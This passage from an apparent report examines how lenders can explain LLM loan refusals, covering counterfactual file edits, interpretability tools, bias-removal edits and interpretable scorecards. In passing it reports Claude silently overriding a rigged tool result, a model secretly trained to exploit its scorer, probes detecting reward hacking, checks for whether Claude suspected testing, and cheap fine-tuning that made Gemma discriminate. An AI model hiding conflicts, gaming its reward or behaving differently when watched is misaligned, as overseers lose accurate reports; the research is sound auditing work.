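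Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own answers. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data, and did about as well as a stronger model that read the same conversation. Training them to write open explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This second result is less encouraging for lenders, because a refusal letter is an open explanation.

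The evidence conflicts on whether a model has any special access to its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on their measure than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage, because a model trained on data about a second model predicted the second model as well as it predicted itself. If there is a benefit, it is small, so a lender loses little by having a different LLM draft the letter.

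The investigations are more useful to a lender than the trained models. Each investigation cost about $1 to $2 and involved five to 15 experiments. A lender could afford one for every applicant who asks for an explanation, and the explanation would be based on what the model did with edited files rather than on what it wrote about itself.

### Loan officers' reasons

A loan officer's stated reasons can be wrong too. *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful*, a commentary on Anthropic's study, remarks that "Humans do this too." In an experiment described by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. The experiment didn't test loan officers, but an officer who refuses an applicant because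 he dislikes her accent could just as sincerely say it was because she hadn't been in her job long enough.

Loan officers don't give perfect accounts of their decisions, so it would be unfair to demand one from an LLM. That doesn't excuse a lender from checking the LLM's account, though, because an LLM is much easier to check than an officer. For a few euros, the lender can show it an applicant's file 100 times with one fact changed. This wouldn't work with an officer, who would remember the file. Mistakes also spread further with an LLM, because its bias affects every application the lender receives, not just the files one officer handles.

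An officer has some advantages as a source of reasons. They may remember a doubt they never wrote down, can answer questions about it, and can lose their job for lying.

Many refusals will involve both the officer's reasons and the LLM's. An officer who reads the LLM's recommendation and then refuses the loan may honestly believe that the payslips were the reason. The lender can test this belief against its records. If the officer has followed 99 of the last 100 recommendations to refuse, the letter should explain the LLM's reasons as well as the officer's.

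### From draft to letter

An LLM's account easily meets two of the four tests for a refusal letter, because it is intelligible and specific to the applicant. It is usable only if it is faithful, and its wording is no evidence that it is. But the lender can treat the account as a draft and check it against the model. Suppose the LLM approves the applicant's unchanged file in two of 100 runs. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

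| Statement in the LLM's draft | Change to the file | Approvals in 100 runs | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have been in your job for only eight months | Three years in the job | 97 | Keeps the statement |
| Your debt payments take up 30% of your income | 15% of income | 4 | Removes it as a main reason |
| We would approve you after a year in the job | One year in the job | 35 | Tries longer periods and corrects the advice |
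| We considered your application fairly | None possible | – | Deletes the statement |
| Nothing about her postcode | A postcode in a richer district | 61 | Adds the postcode and investigates |

The last row is the hardest to get right because someone reading the draft would have no reason to test the postcode. The lender needs a standing list of things to change whether or not the LLM mentions them, such as the applicant's name, postcode, first language and tone, and any earlier refusal. A method like that of Arcuschin and colleagues can suggest additions, but it will miss any influence that no person or LLM proposes.

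## Can researchers read the reasons from inside the model?

A lender that edits loan files and reruns its LLM can find only the influences that somebody thought to test. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's output from its internal activity, might reveal others. As an LLM processes a file, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation. The 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 has 48 layers and uses lists of 3,840 numbers, so a 3,000-token loan file produces about 550 million numbers. If the applicant's postcode led to a refusal, its influence passed through these numbers.

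### Probes and features

Much of the research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases in their numbers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in LLMs that grade other models' answers, calls this the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the activations for files from poorer districts average (3, 4) and those for files from richer districts average (1, 4), the direction for "poorer district" is the difference, (2, 0).

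A probe is a simple formula that measures how far an activation lies in one direction. To build one, researchers run many files from known districts through the LLM, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum distinguishes the two groups. Applying the probe to a new file then takes almost no computation. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) used probes to locate bias in GPT-2 Large, a small and old LLM. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on a task. But somebody has to choose what a probe detects, so a probe for districts can't reveal that the LLM marked the applicant down for the tone of her letter.

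A sparse autoencoder doesn't need that choice in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Each direction *d* is a feature, each *f* is the strength of that feature in this activation, and *b* is a constant. Training reduces the difference between the sum and the activation and penalises active features, so most strengths end up at zero. Someone then reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and labels the feature, for example as "recent change of job".

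Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, applied sparse autoencoders to LLMs doing financial tasks. The features that contributed to the output had little to do with the explanations the models wrote. This is another reason not to send an applicant the LLM's own account unchecked, but it doesn't prove that a list of features would be complete, because the autoencoder may not have learned the feature that mattered.

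### Tracing how features lead to an output

An attribution graph is meant to show which active features led to the refusal, which a list of those features doesn't show. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers replace parts of an LLM with a more interpretable stand-in trained to approximate those parts. They then run a prompt through this replacement model and trace the steps of its calculation. The result is a diagram in which points represent features and arrows represent their contributions to later features and to the output.

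In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with the help of a program they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the attribution graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed a feature for the program's 92. The first feature came from an answer Claude had already worked out while reading the question. A similar graph for a loan file might show a lender that the LLM relied on its own estimate of the applicant's income and ignored the payslip.

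### Turning activations into text

The main subject of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the LLM:

1. The first copy receives an activation *h* and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The second copy receives only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing *ĥ*.
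3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

To score their tools, the researchers divide the reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. Perfect reconstruction would score 1, and their tools scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The tool's text can contain inferences that nobody asked about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the tool's text described the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop the Russian replies. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A loan applicant would want to know if an LLM had made an unsupported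 guess about her origins.

The text also contains many false statements. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Researchers can check claims about the passage by reading it, but they can't do this for claims about what the model was doing with the passage, which are the kind an applicant needs.

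Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a newer tool, the J++ lens, which picks out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. They ask readers to treat the work as a preliminary experiment.

### Changing an activation to test a reason

An LLM can represent a fact in its activations without using it. The applicant's postcode is in her file, so a probe may find her district in the activations even if the district has no effect on the recommendation. To check, researchers change that activation during a run and see whether the output changes. They keep the file and the weights the same, so they know that their change caused any systematic difference.

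Researchers can remove a concept's signal from inside the model or add more of it. If the LLM usually approves the applicant once they remove the signal for her district, the district influenced the refusal. If they add a large amount of the same signal while the LLM processes another applicant's file, and it refuses that applicant, this shows only that the district could influence a decision. A large enough change may also alter the answer regardless of its content, so researchers need to compare it with an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

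Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their text descriptions this way. Claude was completing a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit", and the tool's description mentioned a rabbit before Claude wrote the line. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. This worked only about half the time. So the description had captured something that influenced the output, but not reliably enough to be used in a letter explaining a decision to an applicant.

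### Bias in hiring

The most useful experiment on decisions about people concerns job applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had LLMs decide whom to interview from real résumés, changing only the names to signal different races and genders. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, and in a simple version of the task this instruction kept the bias close to zero.

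The bias appeared when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the employer from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The bias was also hard to predict. With Meta's company description, three commercial models were biased when they answered only yes or no, but not when they first wrote out their reasoning. The bias returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective.

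Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and none of its written reasoning acknowledged race or gender. A rejected White or male candidate who received that reasoning as an explanation would not have learned that race or gender was one of the reasons for the rejection.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open-weight models. They ran synthetic texts about people of different races and genders through each model and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's to get a direction. During the hiring task they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups, using the formula

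*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v* is the activation, *u* the direction scaled to length 1, *v*·*u* the position of the activation along that direction, and *b* the midpoint. In the example with two numbers, the midpoint between poorer and richer districts is 2, so an applicant's activation of (3.2, 5) becomes (2, 5). The signal for the district disappears and the other number stays as it was.

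The edit usually reduced the bias to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. Three of the models lost about one point or less on a general knowledge test, but the smaller Gemma 3 lost 3.7. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders, and left out the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would include.

A lender could have found the bias without looking inside the model, by swapping the names. But editing the activations also covers cues that nobody has listed. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and instead mentioned membership of an alumni network, the models favoured graduates of historically Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks edited the activations using the direction they had derived from other texts, and this removed most of that bias too.

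A lender could use the same edit to investigate a single refusal. It would run the file repeatedly with and without the direction for ethnic origin neutralised, and compare the number of approvals. Because the direction can come from synthetic texts, the lender wouldn't need data on its customers' ethnic origin. It would have to word the result carefully, though, because names and colleges also signal social class and prestige, and the direction may include those too.

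### Hidden bias in mortgage decisions

The closest work on credit is *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), by two Bank of England employees writing in their own names. They tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented American mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, location, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It made different decisions on the two applications in only 22 pairs, and favoured the White name about as often as the Black name.

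Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups grew steadily from layer to layer, then almost disappeared in the last one. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations for 32 approved applications with White names. In some of the middle layers, the strongest version turned nearly all approvals into refusals. The opposite change, applied to refused applications with Black names, had little effect. Differences between names from the same racial group also had much less effect, so the result doesn't come merely from changing a name.

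This is strong evidence that the model contains a racial signal capable of changing its decisions, but not that race decided any of the original applications. The natural difference was only about 1% as large as the activations. Multiplying it by 40 made it about 40% of their size, far larger than the change any name produced. For a refused applicant, simply swapping the names is the better test, and it made no difference for nearly all of the 1,500 pairs.

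A supervisor has more reason to worry about the hidden signal. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma discriminate by training just 5,888 new weights, for less than a dollar of computing. They did this deliberately, but cite evidence that retraining a model for another purpose can accidentally remove its safeguards. A lender that adapts an LLM to its own loans should therefore retest it afterwards.

In Qwen2.5 14B, the added signal mainly reversed approvals of applicants with Black names, but in Llama 3.1 8B it produced no reliable reversals. A lender therefore couldn't assume that a result for one LLM holds for another.

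### What it would take to explain one refusal

To base a refusal letter on these methods, the lender would have to complete five steps.

| Step | What the lender needs | Is it possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the model | Its weights, or a provider that runs the tools on the lender's behalf | Yes for open-weight models, no through an API that returns only text |
| Recreate the run | The exact text the LLM read and wrote, and the same version of the model | Yes, if the lender kept both |
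| Identify the features | A dictionary that contains the relevant features, with correct labels | Often not |
| Test them | Repeated runs with each suspected feature removed, and with unrelated changes for comparison | Yes, for a few features |
| Write the reason | A fact the applicant recognises and can dispute | Only if the feature corresponds to such a fact |

The lender can recreate the run that led to the refusal by feeding the stored text back into the same model. An LLM picks its words partly at random, but its activations depend only on the text so far, so they will be the same apart from small rounding differences. The lender can then examine the original run, whereas rerunning an edited file produces new answers.

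The process usually fails when the lender tries to identify the features. Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers of Gemma with ready-made sparse autoencoders and found no feature for race, although their other tests had shown that the signal was there. They suggest that the model spreads the signal over many features or that the autoencoders' dictionaries were too small. A lender reading the list of features would not have noticed that race was missing. Labelling the features that do appear is also slow. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes manual analysis as the bottleneck in reading attribution graphs and proposes a way to speed it up.

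Text descriptions avoid the labelling, but they require generating a lot of text. The tool of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one layer for a 3,000-token file would take 1.5 million tokens, or roughly a million words. In practice, the lender would have to describe only a sample of the activations. When the researchers sampled 50 tokens per response to see whether Claude suspected it was being tested, they sometimes missed suspicions that Claude had written elsewhere in the response.

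Even if every earlier step has worked, the lender can still get the letter wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Suppose removing a feature labelled "informal writing" gets the applicant approved. The lender still has to find out whether the feature responds to her spelling, her greeting or signs that she learned the language as an adult. These would give her very different grounds for a complaint.

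### How far the research has come

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that attribution graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of the published examples were a sentence or two long, so a lender has little reason to expect a better success rate with a much longer input, such as a file full of bank statements.

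Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but has since shifted its focus to safety research that could be useful within six to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Anthropic already used text descriptions of activations when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using them to form hypotheses and then checking those by other methods.

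Lindsey also says this work is becoming more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this trend continues, lenders will find less and less of a model's reasoning in the traces they store.

Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights, without first using a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, labelling will become much easier and a missing feature will be less of a danger, but the lender would still have to work out which few of a huge number of neurons made the difference for one applicant.

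### What auditors and applicants can get from these tools

An auditor can use a tool that is often wrong, because checking a false lead only takes time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers. AI agents had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents that could read text descriptions of its activations sometimes succeeded without seeing any of its training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. A supervisor could investigate a lending model in the same way, or neutralise the direction for ethnic origin in the model's activations across thousands of files and count how many decisions change. A supervisor that finds no problem should still be cautious. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that the limits of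 many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

An applicant is in a weaker position, since she receives a single explanation and can't inspect the model to check it. If a description gets the theme right but the details wrong, she could end up trying to correct a debt that isn't in her file. The lender therefore shouldn't copy anything from these tools into its letter, but it can use them to decide what to test. Suppose the text for several tokens suggests that the LLM has classed her as a recent immigrant, although her file doesn't mention where she was born. The lender can correct the grammar in her covering letter, leave every fact unchanged, and run both versions 100 times. If approvals rise from two to 60, it can tell her that the language of her letter counted against her and give the test results as evidence.

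## Can a lender design the decision so that it can be explained?

A lender can use SHAP, counterfactual tests and interpretability tools to try to recover reasons from a model it has already chosen. It could avoid much of this work by choosing a model whose reasons anyone can read. It could also use an LLM only for tasks that need one, such as reading documents, and have a simpler model or a person make the decision.

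### The case against explaining opaque models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Like Rao, she expects a post-hoc explanation to differ from the model for some people. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and no applicant can tell whether hers is wrong.

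This objection mostly doesn't apply to counterfactuals, because the lender can check them on the model itself. Rudin still considers them insufficient, partly because what counts as the smallest change differs from person to person. Cutting debt payments by €100 a month may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, and the software lacks the information to distinguish them.

Rudin also finds that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the inputs are already meaningful, as income and missed payments are. She therefore rejects the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped more, because it exposed problems in the data that her team could then correct.

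Models with few inputs also leave less room for data-entry mistakes. COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use, has more than 130 inputs. Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. At that rate, 39% of loan applications with 50 inputs would contain an error, compared with 4% of applications with four inputs.

### Reading a refusal off a scorecard

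The invented scorecard gave the applicant 80 points when she needed 85. These are its complete rules, with her answers in bold.

| Question | Fewest points | Middle | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Under €1,500: 10 | **€1,500 to €2,499: 25** | €2,500 or more: 40 |
| Share of income that goes to existing debts | Over 40%: 5 | **25% to 40%: 20** | Under 25%: 35 |
| Time in current job | **Under one year: 5** | One to five years: 15 | Over five years: 25 |
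| Missed payments in the last two years | Two or more: 0 | One: 15 | **None: 30** |

Any one of three changes would get her the loan. An income of €2,500 or debt payments below 25% of her income would bring her to 95 points, and a year in the job would bring her to 90. At her current income, her debt payments would have to fall from €630 a month to less than €525. The lender can list all three changes and let her judge which is easiest.

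The card allows only 81 combinations of answers, so a supervisor could check every possible result, and would also see that the card doesn't ask for a postcode. The supervisor would still need data on real applicants to find out whether a question disadvantages a particular group. For example, the question about time in the job might disadvantage recent immigrants.

Making a good scorecard takes work. According to Rudin, rounding the weights of a logistic regression into points tends to produce an inaccurate one. Her alternative is to have software search for the card that minimises

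(share of past cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of terms).

With λ = 0.01, the model keeps a term only if the term reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is difficult because the points must be whole numbers.

### Additive models

A scorecard treats an income of €1,500 the same as one of €2,499. An additive model replaces the bands with a curve for each input and adds up the values. If *p* is the probability of repayment,

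log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) describes a popular version that builds each curve from small decision trees. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) explain in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* that the software takes the inputs one at a time, fits a small tree to the remaining error, and repeats this up to ten thousand times. It then combines each input's trees into a single curve, which the lender can plot.

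Suppose β₀ is 1.2 and the applicant's values are −0.1 for income, −0.2 for debts, −0.5 for time in the job and +0.3 for her payment record. The total is 0.7, which corresponds to a 67% chance of repayment, and the lender requires 70%. If the curve for time in the job rises to −0.1 at one year, her total at that point will be 1.1 and her chance of repayment 75%. Unlike with SHAP, she can safely add and subtract these numbers, because a change in one input has the same effect on the total whatever her other answers are.

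A model this simple can't count high debt more heavily against people who have also missed payments unless the lender adds a term for that pair of inputs. Schwartz and colleagues tried up to nine such pairs on LendingClub loans and improved the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies defaults, by at most 0.4%. One pair linked high incomes and small loans to a higher risk of default than low incomes and large loans. A loan officer can spot this oddity in a plot and remove the pair, but it could go unnoticed in a neural network.

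Additive models can also grow too large to explain. A list of 87 contributions, one for each input in the LendingClub data, would be faithful but very hard to understand. Schwartz and colleagues found that using more than the ten most important inputs brought no substantial improvement.

Researchers have built such a model for a competition run by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes a two-layer additive model with 23 inputs. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports that the researchers' system, which also gives a short explanation of each decision, won a recognition award from FICO.

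### What simplicity costs in accuracy

*Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, a study of credit decisions, treats the trade-off as real, with accuracy and comprehensibility as features that a lender has to balance.

Lenders usually compare models by their AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks defaulters as riskier than borrowers who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) and *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) report AUCs for models tested on credit card customers in Taiwan. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) tests whether daily records of borrowers' behaviour improve predictions.

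| Study | Logistic regression | Tree-based model | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | 0.665 | 0.669 | Additive model: 0.674 |
| *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* | 0.890 | 0.894 | Logistic regression with daily records: 0.900 |
| Kanziga and colleagues | 0.719 | 0.775 | Logistic regression with a tree-based correction: 0.776 |
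| *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* | 0.866 | 0.936 | Neural network: 0.931 |
| AlMarri and colleagues | – | 0.73 | Best LLM: 0.67 |
| Datta and Prahallad | – | 0.79 | LLM: 0.72 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, because outcomes are easier to predict in some datasets than in others. Tree-based models barely beat logistic regression in the top two rows, but they lead by about six points in the third row and about seven in the fourth.

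A lead of seven points can affect many people. The test data in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* include 5,095 borrowers who repaid. With each model at its own cut-off, a lender would have refused 570 of them using logistic regression and only 22 using boosted trees. A different cut-off would have spared some of the 570 but led to more defaults. A reliable borrower who is wrongly refused gains little from a perfect explanation. The study didn't include an additive model, so we can't tell from it whether the lender could have avoided these refusals without an opaque model.

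Better data can sometimes replace a more complex model, as Rudin argues. The logistic regression performed about as well as boosted trees when it had daily records, but with only month-end records it was no longer significantly better than ordinary logistic regression.

The way researchers test the models may also affect how they compare. Schwartz and colleagues trained theirs on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones, which is closer to what a lender does. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* split older LendingClub loans at random, and its boosted trees clearly beat logistic regression. Complex models may lose some of their advantage when conditions change, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

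Neither neural networks nor LLMs had an advantage over tree-based models. But the LLMs received only tables of facts, so these results don't show what a lender could gain by having an LLM read documents.

### Who gets a loan and who gets an explanation

Supporters of complex models argue that these models can help people with little credit history. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) suggests that lenders could use them to extend credit to millions of people who are hard to assess with traditional models, a disproportionate number of them Black, Hispanic or on low incomes.

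*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) makes the most developed case against restricting lenders to simple models. It uses about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables. An unrestricted lender would have approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Limiting the lender to a simple linear model narrowed this gap by only one point and made its predictions considerably worse. The gap almost disappeared when the regulator allowed a complex model but controlled how it used the few variables most closely related to minority status.

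This is a good argument against crude models, but the simple model was a linear regression on a few variables, so the argument may not apply to an additive model with curves. The explanations also serve a regulator that wants to control a whole model, and they wouldn't tell a refused applicant why she was refused.

Kanziga and colleagues try to keep both accuracy and readability. Their hybrid starts with a logistic regression's estimate *p* and adds a correction *c* from boosted trees. For each person they calculate the readable share,

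ρ = |*p*| / (|*p*| + |*c*|),

and treat a result below 0.7 as mainly the work of the opaque part. They also tested the hybrid on survey data from four East African countries. Rural people fell below 0.7 more often than urban people, by 18 percentage points, and people with at most primary education more often than those with more schooling, by 32 points. The people whom complex models are supposed to help could therefore get the worst explanations.

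The survey asked about bank accounts rather than loans. Part of the gap may also come from the formula. A correction of 0.05 gives a readable share of 92% if *p* is 0.6, but only 67% if *p* is 0.1. Groups less likely to have an account tend to have lower estimates, and so lower shares.

A lender could instead use an opaque neural network only to overturn refusals. The lender would approve everyone who scores at least 85 points on the scorecard, and use the network to find reliable borrowers among the rest. A refused applicant would still get useful advice, because reaching 85 points would get her the loan whatever the network's result. But the lender couldn't explain in its letter why the network didn't overturn her refusal, and it would have to check whether the network overturns refusals more often for some groups than for others.

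### An LLM reads the documents and a scorecard decides

An LLM can extract facts from payslips and bank statements and use them to fill in the scorecard. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea, the concept bottleneck model, which puts a layer of concepts that people can understand between the input and the prediction. *CredWise* (2026), a proposed system of AI agents for credit assessment, also uses a prediction model as one part of a larger process.

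How the LLM got from the document to the answer remains unexplained, but the applicant can check the answer without knowing that. If the LLM misreads her income as €1,200, she gets 10 points for it instead of 25. The letter lists the wrong income, so she can send in her payslip again. Better still, the lender could show her the completed card, with the passage that supports each answer, before scoring it.

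The design fails if the scorecard includes questions of opinion. If one question is whether the applicant has "stable employment", for example, the LLM's judgment decides how many points she gets, and the scorecard only adds them up. Each question should therefore have an answer that a document can prove wrong.

Even a factual input can hide other reasons for a decision. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that an earlier default ranked only sixteenth of 17 inputs, and attributes this to the loan's grade, an internal rating that already reflected credit history. An explanation that cites the grade but not the default could be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant. A scorecard that includes a credit agency's score has the same problem.

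### An LLM recommends and a person decides

A loan officer can read the LLM's recommendation, examine the documents and record the reasons for the decision. But the recommendation and its influence on the officer remain unexplained. An officer who agrees with the recommendation may copy the reasons it gives into the record.

Rudin also warns that some judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which they are supposed to consider separately. Similarly, a loan officer who sees only "recommend refusal" may count the applicant's short time in her job against her without knowing that the LLM has already done so.

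The lender could have the officer record a provisional decision before seeing the LLM's recommendation, and explain any change afterwards. If the officer would have refused the applicant anyway, the recorded grounds can go into the letter. If the LLM changed the officer's mind, the lender has to test the LLM's reasons. This takes more of the officer's time, which many lenders hope to save by using an LLM.

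Datta and Prahallad recommend a combination that is worse for explanations, in which a conventional model helps write the LLM's prompt. Even if this improves the prediction, the LLM still produces the result, so the last step remains opaque.

### A conventional model decides and an LLM writes the letter

Bello and colleagues propose using LLMs to turn technical explanations into ordinary language and answer people's follow-up questions, with loan approval as their example. A letter written this way can be no more faithful than the technical explanation the LLM receives, and the LLM may change that explanation when rewording it.

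*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* tested how well LLMs preserve such an explanation. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on LendingClub loans, then ranked 24 inputs by their contributions to each of 500 results, using SHAP for the boosted trees. They told GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reproduce each ranking exactly. The LLMs reproduced it correctly in 2,999 of 3,000 cases. The one mistake changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in the name of an input about missed payments.

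The LLMs did much worse when they saw the applicant's data and the predicted risk but not the ranking. They got 6% to 23% right on average when asked for the four most important inputs. Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would get about 17% right. With two worked examples in the prompt, the best average was 52%.

Even the nearly perfect copying is less reassuring than it looks, because the LLMs only had to reproduce a list, which is much easier than writing a letter. They didn't have to write sentences or say whether an input had raised or lowered the risk.

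*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* shows how an LLM can misstate the reasons for a credit decision. The researchers combined several models into an ensemble, averaged its SHAP and LIME results, and gave the top four inputs to phi-2, a small LLM, to explain. In the audited case, a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 sought a $92,000 loan for a venture, and the ensemble estimated a 94% risk of default. Phi-2 wrote that the applicant's age, income and purpose increased the risk, although the attributions showed that all three had reduced it. Its explanation omitted the size of the loan, which had raised the risk nearly three times as much as any other input.

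One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and a current LLM would probably make fewer such mistakes. The researchers suggest checking automatically that the text names only inputs from the list, gets the direction of each input's effect right and includes the most important input. If the text fails, the lender sends a standard template instead.

These checks compare the letter with the attributions, which may be unreliable. In the audit, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but their rankings of those eight had a correlation of only 0.43, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). LIME's top input came eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Averaging the two rankings produces an order that neither method supports, and a letter in which an LLM copies that order perfectly would still pass the checks. A lender that uses a scorecard can avoid both unreliable attributions and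 LLM errors by filling a template with the actual points.

### Does Article 86 require an explainable design?

The AI Act bans certain practices but no type of model. Article 13 requires a provider to describe its system's capacity for explanation only "where applicable", which suggests that the legislators expected some high-risk systems to have little such capacity. Rudin likewise reads the GDPR as requiring an explanation but not an interpretable model. She proposes two alternative rules, neither of which is in Article 86. The stricter one would prohibit opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are.

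The lender chooses the model and must explain the decision. Selbst and Powles accepted that a legal duty can rule out a technology that cannot meet it, and the CJEU has held under the GDPR that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain. So a lender shouldn't use a system to refuse credit if it can't find out why the system refused someone.

The two arguments are compatible. Article 86 leaves the choice of model to the lender, which bears the risk of being unable to explain the result. That risk is modest for a network with 50 numerical inputs, but much greater for an LLM that assesses an applicant's whole file, because the lender may never think to test the detail that affected the decision.

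Banking supervision already comes closer to Rudin's position. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the European Banking Authority recommends that banks avoid overly complex models for calculating their capital requirements if simpler ones give similar results. That advice doesn't cover Article 86, but a lender could sensibly apply it to loan decisions. The lender would train an additive model on its own past loans, compare it with the network, and keep the network only if its extra accuracy is worth the extra work of explaining each refusal.

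## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A lender that knows why it refused a loan still has to tell the applicant in a way she can use. She might use the explanation to correct a mistake, recognise discrimination, contest the refusal or change something before she applies again. The experiments closest to her situation mostly measured whether people who read an explanation consider the decision fair or trust the system behind it, which is easier to measure than whether they can act on the explanation.

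### How fair a refusal seems

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies in the United Kingdom. Participants read short stories about people whom a computer had turned down, for instance for a loan or a promotion, along with one of four kinds of explanation. They rated on a five-point scale whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. The loan versions in this table are illustrations.

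| Explanation | Loan version |
|---|---|
| Influence of each fact | Your existing debts counted −7 |
| Change that would have altered the result | With £2,000 more income you would have got the loan |
| Similar past customer | Joel had similar debts and did not repay |
| Statistics about a group | We refuse 30% of applicants your age |

In the first study, 19 people thought aloud as they read. Some found real grounds for objecting. One thought the −7 for existing debts was disproportionate, and another complained that a statistic about women gave "no information you can do anything with". A third, however, approved of a refusal because the lender had named an alternative.

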